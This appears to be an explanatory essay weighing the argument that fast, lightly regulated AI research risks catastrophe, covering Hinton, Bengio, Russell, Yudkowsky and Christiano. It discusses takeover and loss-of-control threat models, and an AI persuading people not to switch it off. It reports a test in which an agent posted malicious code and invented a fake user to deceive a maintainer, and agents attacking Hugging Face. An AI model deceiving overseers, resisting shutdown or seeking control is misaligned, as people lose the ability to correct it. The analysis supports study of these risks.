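# The argument that fast, lightly regulated AI research will end in catastrophe without urgent intervention

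## What the argument claims and what it depends on

Many leading AI researchers argue that AI systems are growing more capable faster than people are learning to control them, and that too few rules constrain the companies that build them. They warn that if this continues, it could end in catastrophe, at worst human extinction. They conclude that governments should intervene urgently, while doing so can still change the outcome.

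Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, is the best-known of them, and several heads of AI companies have given similar warnings since 2023. Some think a catastrophe is likely, while others think only that the risk is too large to ignore. The argument combines a forecast about technology, a theory of what training does to a machine, and a judgement about policy. Someone can accept the forecast and still reject the policy, so the parts need separate treatment.

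### How developers make an AI model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers first pre-train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no specialised purpose.

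Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and a scoring process rewards some and penalises others. The score can be based on human judges' preferences or, for mathematics and computer code, on an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Developers often turn the finished model into an AI agent by adding software that gives it a memory, a web browser and other tools, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

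Developers choose the data and the rewards, and the training algorithm finds weights that score well, so nobody writes the model's behaviour directly. The model's inner workings remain poorly understood, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so developers rely heavily on tests to learn what it will do. The report also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes the tests less informative.

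Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all such work. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and a system that doesn't pursue them is misaligned. Loss of control means people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their wishes. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a society or larger, and an existential catastrophe is human extinction or a comparably permanent loss.

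People define "catastrophe" and "existential catastrophe" differently, which matters when comparing their probability estimates. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), defines existential catastrophes to include extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a world in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a world in which AI systems hold political power but let people run their private lives. It sets the threshold for "catastrophe" at millions of deaths. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% may therefore agree with someone who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 5%.

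### Five premises and a conclusion

1. Capability: AI that matches or exceeds people may come soon, and progress may accelerate.
2. Goals: present methods do not ensure that such AI wants what we want.
3. Harm: such AI, acting by itself or in the hands of people who misuse it, could cause a catastrophe.
4. Competition: companies and states, under weak rules, will not hold back enough by themselves.
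5. Remedy: intervention now would cut the risk at an acceptable cost, and waiting would lose the chance.

Conclusion: governments should intervene urgently.

Philosophers have divided the argument into premises in other ways. Cappelen and colleagues use two: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six to argue for an existential catastrophe by 2070. A paper introduced online as *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* starts from the claim that superintelligence is possible and would escape human control. It adds the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. All three versions conclude that AI is dangerous. The case for a law also needs claims about how companies behave and what governments can achieve,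 which Competition and Remedy supply.

### What fails without each premise

Without the Capability premise, AI could still do damage, as any technology can, but the argument would no longer justify emergency measures. The premise would fail if the science turned out to be too hard, an outcome Cappelen and colleagues call a "technical plateau". Critics sometimes attack the premise by arguing that superintelligence is an incoherent idea, because intelligence is a bundle of abilities and not one quantity that can keep increasing. This objection is not enough, because millions of AI systems at roughly human level, running large parts of the economy and the weapons systems, might be dangerous even if none of them were superintelligent. The word "soon" can be disputed separately, since the two-premise argument covers the next few thousand years and could be sound without giving anyone a reason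 to hurry.

If Goals is false, AI systems do what their developers intend, which removes the main way humans could lose control of them. Misuse would still be possible, since an obedient system is as useful to a terrorist as to anyone else. Even if Goals is true, danger doesn't follow from it alone, because an unintended goal might be harmless. The argument usually adds instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources help with nearly any goal, so agents with very different goals would tend to seek them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists two further conditions for catastrophic risk. Developers must be unable to remove this tendency reliably before they release the agents, and superhuman agents that seek power must be able to do catastrophic harm.

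That last step belongs to the premise Harm. If Harm is false, a powerful AI system may well go wrong, but people notice and switch it off in time, or the damage stays small enough to repair. Harm is difficult to reject because AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, and people would have to prevent all of them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. Showing that an AI would never intend to kill anyone rules out only one of these five categories. However, the paper presents these futures as possibilities that people can avoid, and its taxonomy does not show how likely they are.

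The argument needs Competition to explain why the danger is a reason for law. If Competition is false, the danger may still be real, but companies will see it and slow down voluntarily. The evidence is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. It also finds that such efforts remain largely voluntary and that the pace of development can push developers to put speed before managing risk. Cappelen and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a race in which the whole world would have to agree to stop, although each participant gains by continuing. If the race is so fierce that no company can leave it, governments will probably find it hard to leave too, so the strongest arguments for Competition are also arguments against the next premise, Remedy.

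Without Remedy, action may be pointless, too expensive, or premature even if the danger is real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which early action may be ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Some critics accept a danger and dispute only the proposed response. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one such argument, which holds that AI can threaten human existence only through human failings, that we have reason to work on those failings anyway, and that there is therefore little need to spend significant resources on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover. The paper marks the final step as open to debate. That step is doubtful because, even if human failings are always part of the cause, correcting them could take far longer than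 building the AI systems.

Writing out the premises is useful because people who argue about AI risk leave many of them unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of AI language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and much less about values or present facts.

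Their comparison of two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, is an example. Both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up with attacks, as they have in the past, and breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. Of the five premises, they dispute Capability (how fast it arrives) and Harm (whether people can recover from mistakes). Evidence could help resolve a dispute of this kind, although the guests of one podcast are not a representative sample of expert opinion.

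### A weak claim and a strong one

The argument can be made as a weak claim, that the risk is large enough to justify action, or as a strong claim, that catastrophe will probably happen unless somebody prevents it. People on both sides switch between the two, and a good objection to the strong claim often doesn't refute the weak one.

Carlsmith clearly holds only the weak claim. In 2021 he put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Even the first figure, which makes catastrophe unlikely, is a higher risk than most people would accept to board an aircraft.

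Some simple arithmetic shows how far apart the claims are. In the model that Cappelen and colleagues propose, humanity has four layers of protection: the science stalls, the world bans the research, powerful AI turns out to have goals that leave us alone, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that do not. One working layer is enough. The chance of destruction is therefore

P(doom) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

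where each f is the chance that a layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Suppose someone has no idea about any of them and gives each an even chance. The result is one in sixteen, or about 6%. To push it below one in a thousand, that person would have to trust every layer at about 82%. To push it above one half, every layer would have to fail with a probability of about 84%. Uncertainty all the way down leads to the weak claim, while the strong claim takes confident pessimism at each step. Cappelen and colleagues draw the first half of this lesson: ruling out any significant risk would take unreasonable confidence in the survival stories.

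The estimate depends on how many layers the model counts, since a fifth layer at even odds would halve the risk. Even odds chosen to represent ignorance are also not evidence about the actual risk. The paper openly acknowledges that its framing moves the burden of proof onto sceptics, who must explain how humanity survives, but a sceptic may reasonably reject that burden. The model is more useful for showing how much intervention would reduce the risk. A ban is one of the four layers, so with no prospect of a ban, the risk is the product of the other three layers' chances of failure, which is one in eight at even odds. The prospect of a ban, also at even odds, reduces it to one in sixteen.

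Even the weak claim is disputed. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for a significant existential risk from power-seeking AI depends on a strong form of instrumental convergence, which none of the leading defences establishes. If he is right, the weak claim loses one important support, though the risks of misuse and accidents would still support it.

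How much risk is "enough" also depends on the action being justified. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, and concludes that this justifies continued monitoring by regulators who have other risks to watch. This is a very modest version of the weak claim. A small risk is enough to justify a duty to report accidents, which imposes little burden, but a worldwide halt to research would need a much larger one. People who want drastic measures therefore tend to make the strong claim.

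### The argument before 2023

Most of these premises are older than the technology. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and eventually take control, according to a timeline of early ideas in lukeprog's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The mathematician Wiener gave Goals its classic form in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), arguing that if a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, they should check beforehand that the "purpose put into the machine" is what they truly want. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The statistician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines in 1959, but his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens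 by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Competition appears by 1966, when the writer Cade argued that a nation led by a superior machine would dominate the world, so somebody would build one sooner or later. Good came close to the weak claim in 1970, when he said, as quoted by lukeprog, that even if such a machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the stakes were so enormous that it was not too early to think about it. In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained in The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* that little serious research on the risks was being done outside a few non-profit institutes. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*,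 asked for more research on making AI do what people want, but not for regulation or a pause. Its first signers included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. People who would later disagree sharply signed it, including LeCun and Hinton.

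## Geoffrey Hinton's version of the argument

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist at the University of Toronto who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made modern machine learning possible, according to Callaway (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton*. He worked on neural networks for about fifty years, during most of which the prevailing view was that intelligence came from manipulating symbols by logical rules. His best-known research concerns backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks. The algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer, then sends the error backward through the layers to calculate, for every connection at once, whether strengthening or weakening it would slightly improve the answer. When Mounk credited him with the algorithm in the podcast interview *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial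 Intelligence*, Hinton replied that many people had invented it and that his own group's contribution, in 1986, was to show that it could learn the meanings of words.

### What changed his mind

Hinton left Google in May 2023, after about a decade there, so that he could "blow the whistle", he told WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. His alarm was recent. In a June 2025 interview on the podcast The Diary of a CEO (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025), he said that others had recognised twenty years earlier that AI might one day surpass humans, and that he had been slow to see it. The networks of that time were so much worse than people at vision and language that the worry seemed silly.

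The University of Toronto, reporting on a talk he gave later in 2023, attributes the change to the rapid progress of language models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, and to the fact that digital systems can be copied and can share what they learn. Hinton says the second reason was decisive. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he says he had always assumed that making AI work more like the brain would make it smarter, until he suddenly realised that digital systems already had something "much better than our brains".

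### Digital copies and mortal brains

Hinton's argument begins with the separation of software from hardware in digital computers. Everything a neural network has learned is in its weights, a long list of numbers, so any suitable machine that loads the list will run exactly the same model. If one machine breaks, another can take over. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, says this makes the model "immortal". The design requires a lot of energy and precise manufacturing, because every chip has to follow its instructions exactly.

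Hinton also considered the opposite design, which he calls mortal computation. It would use cheap, low-power analog hardware, in which no two pieces behave quite alike, and a learning procedure that exploits the peculiarities of each piece. In 2022 he proposed a candidate procedure, the Forward-Forward algorithm, which replaces backpropagation's backward pass with a second forward pass. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), by other researchers, extends the method and describes it as promising for analog chips. The drawback of mortal computation is that, as in brains, the learned connection strengths work only in the hardware that learned them, so the knowledge is lost when that hardware fails.

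Sharing is where the two designs differ most. Suppose that *n* copies of a digital model start with the same weights, *w*. Each copy reads different data and computes how it would like to change its weights: the first copy wants the change Δw₁, the second Δw₂, and so on. The copies then average these changes, and every copy applies the result:

w(new) = w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δwₙ) / n

The copies are now identical again, and each has learned something from all *n* sets of data, although it processed only one. A thousand copies could each process a different part of a library, and every copy would benefit from the whole library.

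This works because each weight plays the same role in every copy. Two brains have no such correspondence, so copying one person's connection strengths into another person's brain would be useless even if it were possible, and people have to use language instead. In Hinton's simplified account, a listener's brain tries to predict the speaker's next word and adjusts its connections when the word is a surprise. The listener learns more from "fish and cucumber" than from "fish and chips", which is so predictable that it teaches almost nothing. Machines can also learn indirectly through a process called distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. In the abstract of his May 2023 lecture "Two Paths to Intelligence", which appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), Hinton calls education of this kind "a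 slow and painful process".

Hinton says in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they average their changes. A spoken sentence carries only about 100 bits, according to *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, one viewer's notes on a lecture he gave. Transmitting a trillion bits by speech would therefore take ten billion sentences, or about 317 years at one sentence every second. Hinton concluded in the 2023 abstract that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge and "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

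### Whether faster sharing implies danger

The ratio of ten billion compares how much information two channels can carry, and it overstates the difference in useful knowledge. A copy sends a number for every connection, even if its data gave no reason to change that connection, and much of what it sends will repeat what other copies send. A sentence contains few bits but can convey a lot, because the listener interprets it using what they already know. "The bridge is out," for example, can change a driver's whole route. Nobody knows the ratio for useful knowledge, though digital copies would probably still share far more of it than people do.

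Hinton's second piece of evidence is that the largest chatbots know far more than any person, though they have about a trillion connections and the human brain has about 100 trillion. In a 60 Minutes interview that Digital Scholarship quotes, he inferred that the chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". His later conversation with Mounk suggests instead that a chatbot knows more mainly because it has read far more, and that a person learns much more from each experience. The largest models learn from trillions of examples, while a human life lasts only about two billion seconds. A brain therefore has roughly 50,000 connections for each second of experience, while a model has at least one example for each connection. Hinton told Mounk that the brain and backpropagation are solving somewhat different problems, which is a more careful claim than that one of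 them is better.

Hinton does not expect the need for data to hold AI back for long. Programs that play chess and Go already generate their own training data by playing against themselves. In May 2026 he argued that language models could do something similar by reasoning (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we're not just creating new beings*). If a model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another belief, it has found, without any new data, an error to correct.

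The contrast between mortal and immortal knowledge also needs qualifying, because human knowledge can outlive the people who hold it. After a physicist dies, her textbooks and students remain, as does the university that will teach the next generation. The fair comparison for a population of digital copies is a whole civilisation with its libraries, which narrows the gap considerably. Some gap remains because every newborn still has to start from the beginning and spend twenty years in education.

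Even if Hinton is right about all of this, his argument supports only the Capability premise, because a system can know a great deal without having any particular goal. Identical copies even help with safety in some ways, since testing one copy is informative about all of them and developers can correct them all together. But a hidden flaw is also present in every copy, and shutting down one machine achieves little if the weights are stored on another.

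AI agents can be dangerous without this kind of sharing. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Hinton said in October 2026 that rogue agents which learn to talk to each other had once seemed like science fiction, and that "it's all happened". He was speaking after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents needed only to talk to each other, as people do when they cooperate.

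### From subgoals to control

In One Decision's podcast interview *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Hinton imagines an AI whose goal is to get from Britain to North America. It will derive the subgoal of getting to an airport without being told to. An agent that couldn't derive subgoals would not be much use. But some subgoals help with almost any goal (the idea of instrumental convergence), and Hinton thinks survival and control are among them. He told the *Atlantic* in September 2026 that a system much smarter than people will often take control from them "because that's the way to get stuff done" (quoted in Ma, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, 2026). This would not require malice from the system or its user.

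Hinton rejects the crudest version of this story, in which a superintelligence misunderstands its instructions. If people told an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, he said in the same interview, a moderately intelligent agent might decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that they wanted less carbon dioxide to have a better world to live in. He worries that an AI can understand what people want without caring about it. At present, he says, the systems' main concern is to achieve whatever goal someone gives them, and human well-being comes second.

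This leaves a gap in the argument, because an AI that understood what people meant, and cared only about doing it, might be quite safe. Hinton must also claim that training gives systems goals other than doing what people mean. He supports this by comparing training to raising a child. Since a network learns its behaviour from data, he says, developers control it much as parents control a child. Developers can reward and punish it, but they cannot change what it does by rewriting a few lines of code. They also train models on almost everything on the web, including, as he often points out, the diaries of serial killers.

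Hinton gives two reasons why switching off a misbehaving AI system might not work, though he calls asking about it "the obvious sensible question". A superintelligent AI could persuade the people in charge of the switch not to use it, and by then it might also be running the data centres and be able to interfere with the mechanism. He thinks persuasion alone could do great harm. As an example, he says Donald Trump invaded the Capitol without going there, just by talking to people.

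Hinton uses three analogies to explain the danger, concerning what AI wants, how it is governed and how it is supervised. On One Decision, he compared AI to a tiger cub, a lovely pet that will grow up able to kill its owner, so the owner needs to be sure that it will never want to. He thinks that any AI smarter than people will be able to wipe them out, so safety has to come from what it wants. In Geneva in April 2026, he compared AI to "a very fast car with no steering wheel" and said that regulation must provide one, according to Okic, in *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer*. The headline mentions brakes, but Hinton said that a car without a steering wheel is in even more trouble than a car without brakes on a hill. In Toronto in November 2026, he said that a human overseeing a much more intelligent system would be like a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult",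 except that the gap in intelligence could be much greater. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports this remark and his observation that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

### Whether the less intelligent can stay in control

The most intelligent people are often not in charge. Politicians give orders to physicists, and shareholders dismiss executives who understand the business far better than they do. Hinton could reply that people differ only slightly in intelligence, and that physicists need the same food, salaries and police as everybody else. This is a fair reply, but it means that control depends on more than intelligence. Laws, mutual dependence and numbers also matter, and people could try to preserve these advantages over AI systems.

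A more intelligent species can't always control a less intelligent one. People have tried for centuries to get rid of rats, without success. But they have also driven many species to extinction without meaning to, by taking over their land, and this is closer to what Hinton fears.

The tiger analogy has a more specific weakness, which is that developers choose an AI's training data and rewards, while a tiger's owner has no say in the predatory instincts it evolved. Developers can also run the same model through thousands of tests and return to an earlier version if they dislike the results. In none of the cases from nature did the weaker party build the stronger one, so the scarcity of examples is weak evidence about AI in either direction. Hinton partly agrees, since he also says that humanity has never dealt with anything smarter than itself and that nobody knows how to estimate the odds.

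Hinton responds to the point about instincts by saying that competition may create them anyway. He argued in May 2026 that human nature came out of long competition between warring bands, which left people loyal to their own group and capable of being extremely nasty to others. Companies are now racing to build the most capable AI, and he doubts that the race will produce systems that are kind to people. This is also an imperfect analogy, because companies compete for customers, who don't want a vicious product. But a system could be pleasant to customers while developers were watching and still have goals that nobody had noticed, so the argument depends on whether developers would detect such goals.

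Checking work is often easier than doing it, so supervising AI may be less hopeless than the analogy of the five-year-old suggests. A child who could never outwit an adult can still see that a window is broken. The child could also ask other adults for help, as developers do when they use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. When Richard Dearlove, a host of One Decision, suggested that AI could control AI, Hinton partly agreed. He hopes that the people with the most resources will build powerful benevolent systems that keep malicious ones under control. But someone would first have to build a system they could trust, and he says nobody knows how to do that.

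One recent case gives some support to both sides. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Hinton in Toronto, described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent invented a second user to argue that the request was reasonable, much as Hinton's argument predicts. But people discovered the deception, so the adult in the analogy doesn't always get away with it, at least for now, though nobody knows how many other deceptions have gone undetected.

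### How his position has moved

After leaving Google, Hinton warned about AI but did not propose a policy. When a journalist from The New Yorker asked what people should do, he answered "I don't know", and hoped that smart young people would study whether anyone could prevent AI from ever wanting to take over. He thought AI was too useful to go away. In July 2025 he still saw no chance of stopping its development, because AI has so many good uses, while nuclear weapons are good only for blowing things up. Outsiders would also find AI development hard to monitor without access to every developer's servers. But he thought rival states could cooperate to prevent an AI takeover, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to prevent nuclear war.

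Hinton's best-known estimate is a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which Lichtenberg gives as the chance of extinction within thirty years. Hinton has never presented it as a calculation. In the Diary of a CEO interview he called it "just gut", a guess between two positions, held by friends and colleagues, that he considered extreme. LeCun expects people to stay in control because they will build AI to be obedient, while the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is confident that superintelligence would kill everyone. Hinton's estimate also depends on his hope that enough clever people, with enough resources, will find a way to build AI that never wants to harm anyone, so it is not his estimate of what would happen if nobody did anything.

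Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that the figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton would probably agree, but confident claims that the risk is negligible aren't grounded on science either. He replied in October that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific. If you heard that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, you wouldn't get on. Here he makes only the weak claim. But the comparison works best for a passenger who can wait for the next bus, and Hinton believes that nobody can stop AI. On his own view humanity is already on board, so the comparison implies that somebody should make AI safer.

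In August 2025 Hinton proposed that companies try to give AI "maternal instincts", so that a superintelligence people could not control would still want to protect them instead of accumulating power over them. The analogy is to a mother responding to her baby's cries, the most familiar case of a less intelligent being getting its way with a more intelligent one.

The proposal describes a goal but no method for reaching it. Evolution produced real maternal instincts over millions of years, and they favour a mother's own children, sometimes at the expense of other children. Mothers also make most of their children's decisions. Cappelen and colleagues count a world in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices as an existential catastrophe, so by their definition a sufficiently protective AI mother could cause one. Hinton would presumably still prefer this to extinction. According to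 a profile published with CEOInterviews' *Dr. Geoffrey Hinton Talk* (2017), he has become slightly more optimistic in the past year or two that people could design AI that cares about them, or AI that only answers questions.

By 2026 Hinton was calling AI systems "beings". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded sharply, writing that researchers are creating "interactive fiction" from programs that predict the language of actual beings. Hinton's argument about subgoals needs only systems that plan and act effectively, whether or not they feel anything, so Lichtenberg goes too far in commenting that much of the urgency disappears if Hinton is wrong to call AI systems beings. Hinton does believe that current systems are conscious, but he rarely discusses consciousness in public because, according to the CEOInterviews profile, it "puts people off from the other safety messages".

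In the autumn of 2026, Hinton's proposals became more concrete and his deadlines shorter. After a closed briefing for US senators on 16 September, he told reporters that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. He said the senators had responded well to a comparison with medicines, which companies must show to be safe before selling them. In a 6 October interview on the podcast Smart Girl Dumb Questions, he argued that the most capable AI models should need similar approval and that one or two years might remain to prepare, according to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), 虎嗅网's Chinese account of the conversation. His reason for urgency was that AI was beginning to help develop the next generation of AI. A week later he told the Guardian that people had "a couple of years to adapt". He also joined Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and about 400 scientists in signing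 a letter that asks for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and record containment failures.

The remarks the press reported in November were gloomier. According to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*, Hinton said that humanity might have been better off without AI and that a serious incident might have to happen before governments regulate it properly. He told Channel 4 News that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind, and that people could still do a lot to prevent it but were not putting in nearly enough effort. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Kennedy (2026), who interviewed him, places him firmly among those who want to slow AI down quickly and reports that he thinks AI is close to being able to develop its own successors without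 human help.

This is in tension with what he told the *Atlantic* in September, that regulation should work like a steering wheel and not like brakes, and that its purpose was not to stop people developing things. The two positions are compatible if safety tests delay some releases as a side effect, as drug trials do. But slowing research requires different laws from making products safer, and Hinton has not clearly said which he would choose if he could have only one.

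The deadlines are also hard to test. Two years without a disaster would not prove Hinton wrong, because he claimed only that the time for preparation would run out. A reader can agree that preparation is urgent without relying much on the number of years, particularly since Hinton compares predicting more than a few years ahead to "looking into fog".

### The radiologist forecast

Constantin reports that Huang said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." The usual example is Hinton's 2016 prediction that radiologists would stop reading scans within five years. They didn't, and Hinton now admits the mistake. He says he had not fully understood what radiologists do and had overlooked the elasticity of healthcare, meaning that people use more care when it becomes cheaper or faster.

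He has since applied the second lesson to jobs. On One Decision, he described a niece who answers letters for a health service and who cut her time per letter from twenty-five minutes to five when she began using a chatbot. An employer with a fixed number of letters needs only a fifth as many people like her. But doctors who became five times more efficient could provide five times as much care, he said, because there is no limit to how much healthcare people could absorb.

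Huang's "all" is false, because Hinton committed his career to neural networks when most of his field thought they would never work, and they did. He underestimated the scale they required, however. He told Mounk that in the 1980s his group might have guessed that the networks needed a thousand times more data and computing power, when in fact they needed a million times more. He has also underestimated progress, saying in 2025 that ten years earlier he did not believe AI would get as far as it has. He has judged well which technology would work but has erred in both directions about when, so his record gives no reason to assume that his present deadlines are too early.

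The radiologist forecast shows a different weakness. Hinton expected machines to become good at reading medical images, and he concluded directly from this what hospitals would do. The argument for catastrophe similarly goes from what a superintelligence could do to what will happen to people. Both steps leave out how institutions react, which is often slowly and sometimes in ways that technologists don't foresee. Those reactions kept radiologists employed after the 2016 forecast, and hospitals had years to find out that Hinton was wrong. The same slowness could be fatal if an AI were trying to take over, since he thinks that in a takeover "you don't get a second chance".

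## How other researchers and company heads make the case

Few others who make this argument rely on Hinton's comparison between brains and digital copies. They stress different premises, and their demands range from outside inspectors in AI companies to a worldwide ban backed by force.

### Bengio and Russell

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, concentrates on the Goals premise. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he discusses Wiener's worry that a machine will pursue the objective people gave it at the expense of everything they forgot to mention. Russell would prefer machines that are unsure what people want. Such a machine has a reason to ask them. It also has a reason to let them switch it off, because their attempt to do that is evidence that it was doing something wrong.

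Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, is the most cited computer scientist besides Hinton. In 2025 he founded a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, to develop AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. He, Russell, Hinton and 22 others set out their case in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which gives two reasons why even well-meaning developers may create systems with unintended goals. The reward used in training rarely captures everything the developers want, and the training data never covers every situation the system will later meet.

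The paper then describes two ways people could lose control of AI. An AI system might seek influence by winning people's trust, acquiring money and copying itself across the world's servers, as computer worms do. Or people might hand control over. A company that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower and more expensive than a competitor that doesn't, so companies, governments and armies may all stop checking. This second path depends on the Competition premise but doesn't require an AI that seeks power, so Thorstad's objection to instrumental convergence doesn't apply to it.

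### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, think nobody will solve these problems in time. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI using anything like present methods.

They argue that because training rewards behaviour, a system may acquire any drives that produce that behaviour. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, yet people invented contraception. It gave them a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, and they invented sweeteners that contain almost none. A superintelligence, they say, would likewise satisfy its drives in ways its makers never expected, probably without keeping humans alive, and it would win any conflict with them. They also argue that humanity gets only one attempt, because tests on a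 system too weak to take over don't reveal what a stronger one would do when it had the chance.

Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty in the book depends on this last step. Engineers normally learn from failures, and AI developers can do the same if lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. They also control training far more closely than evolution controlled our ancestors. Yudkowsky and Soares have reasons to expect that this won't be enough, but those reasons don't yet justify near certainty. Because they assume that somebody builds superintelligence, two of the four layers of protection in Cappelen and colleagues' model have already failed. For the risk to reach 95%, each of the other two would need about a 97.5% chance of failing.

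Their proposals follow from that confidence. They want a treaty that stops the development of superintelligence everywhere and makes it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. States would have to be willing to bomb a data centre that defied the treaty. Somebody who puts the risk at 10% could still support strict rules, but would have to give much more weight to the danger of a war.

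### Christiano

Paul Christiano makes nearly as urgent a case but is less certain than they are. He heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and previously led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Field reports that he and Hinton now regard the technique as a temporary fix because it teaches a system to score well, not necessarily to help.

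In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, and opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth, and a person would be as helpless to stop them as to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will intervene and make it lower.

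A takeover in this sense need not kill everyone. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, and he considers the end of human self-determination terrible even if they didn't. He also told the audience that the most likely cause of death for most of them was an AI accident. This is a weaker claim than saying an accident will probably kill them, since the most likely single cause can still be less likely than all the others combined.

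In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview published a week later, Christiano put the risk of takeover in the coming year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and said it would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they didn't slow down. If only a superintelligence could take over, the two full-speed figures imply a more than 30% chance that one built that quickly would do so. He thinks no single existing method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. These are personal judgements, as Hinton's are, though Christiano has spent his career working on the methods he is judging.

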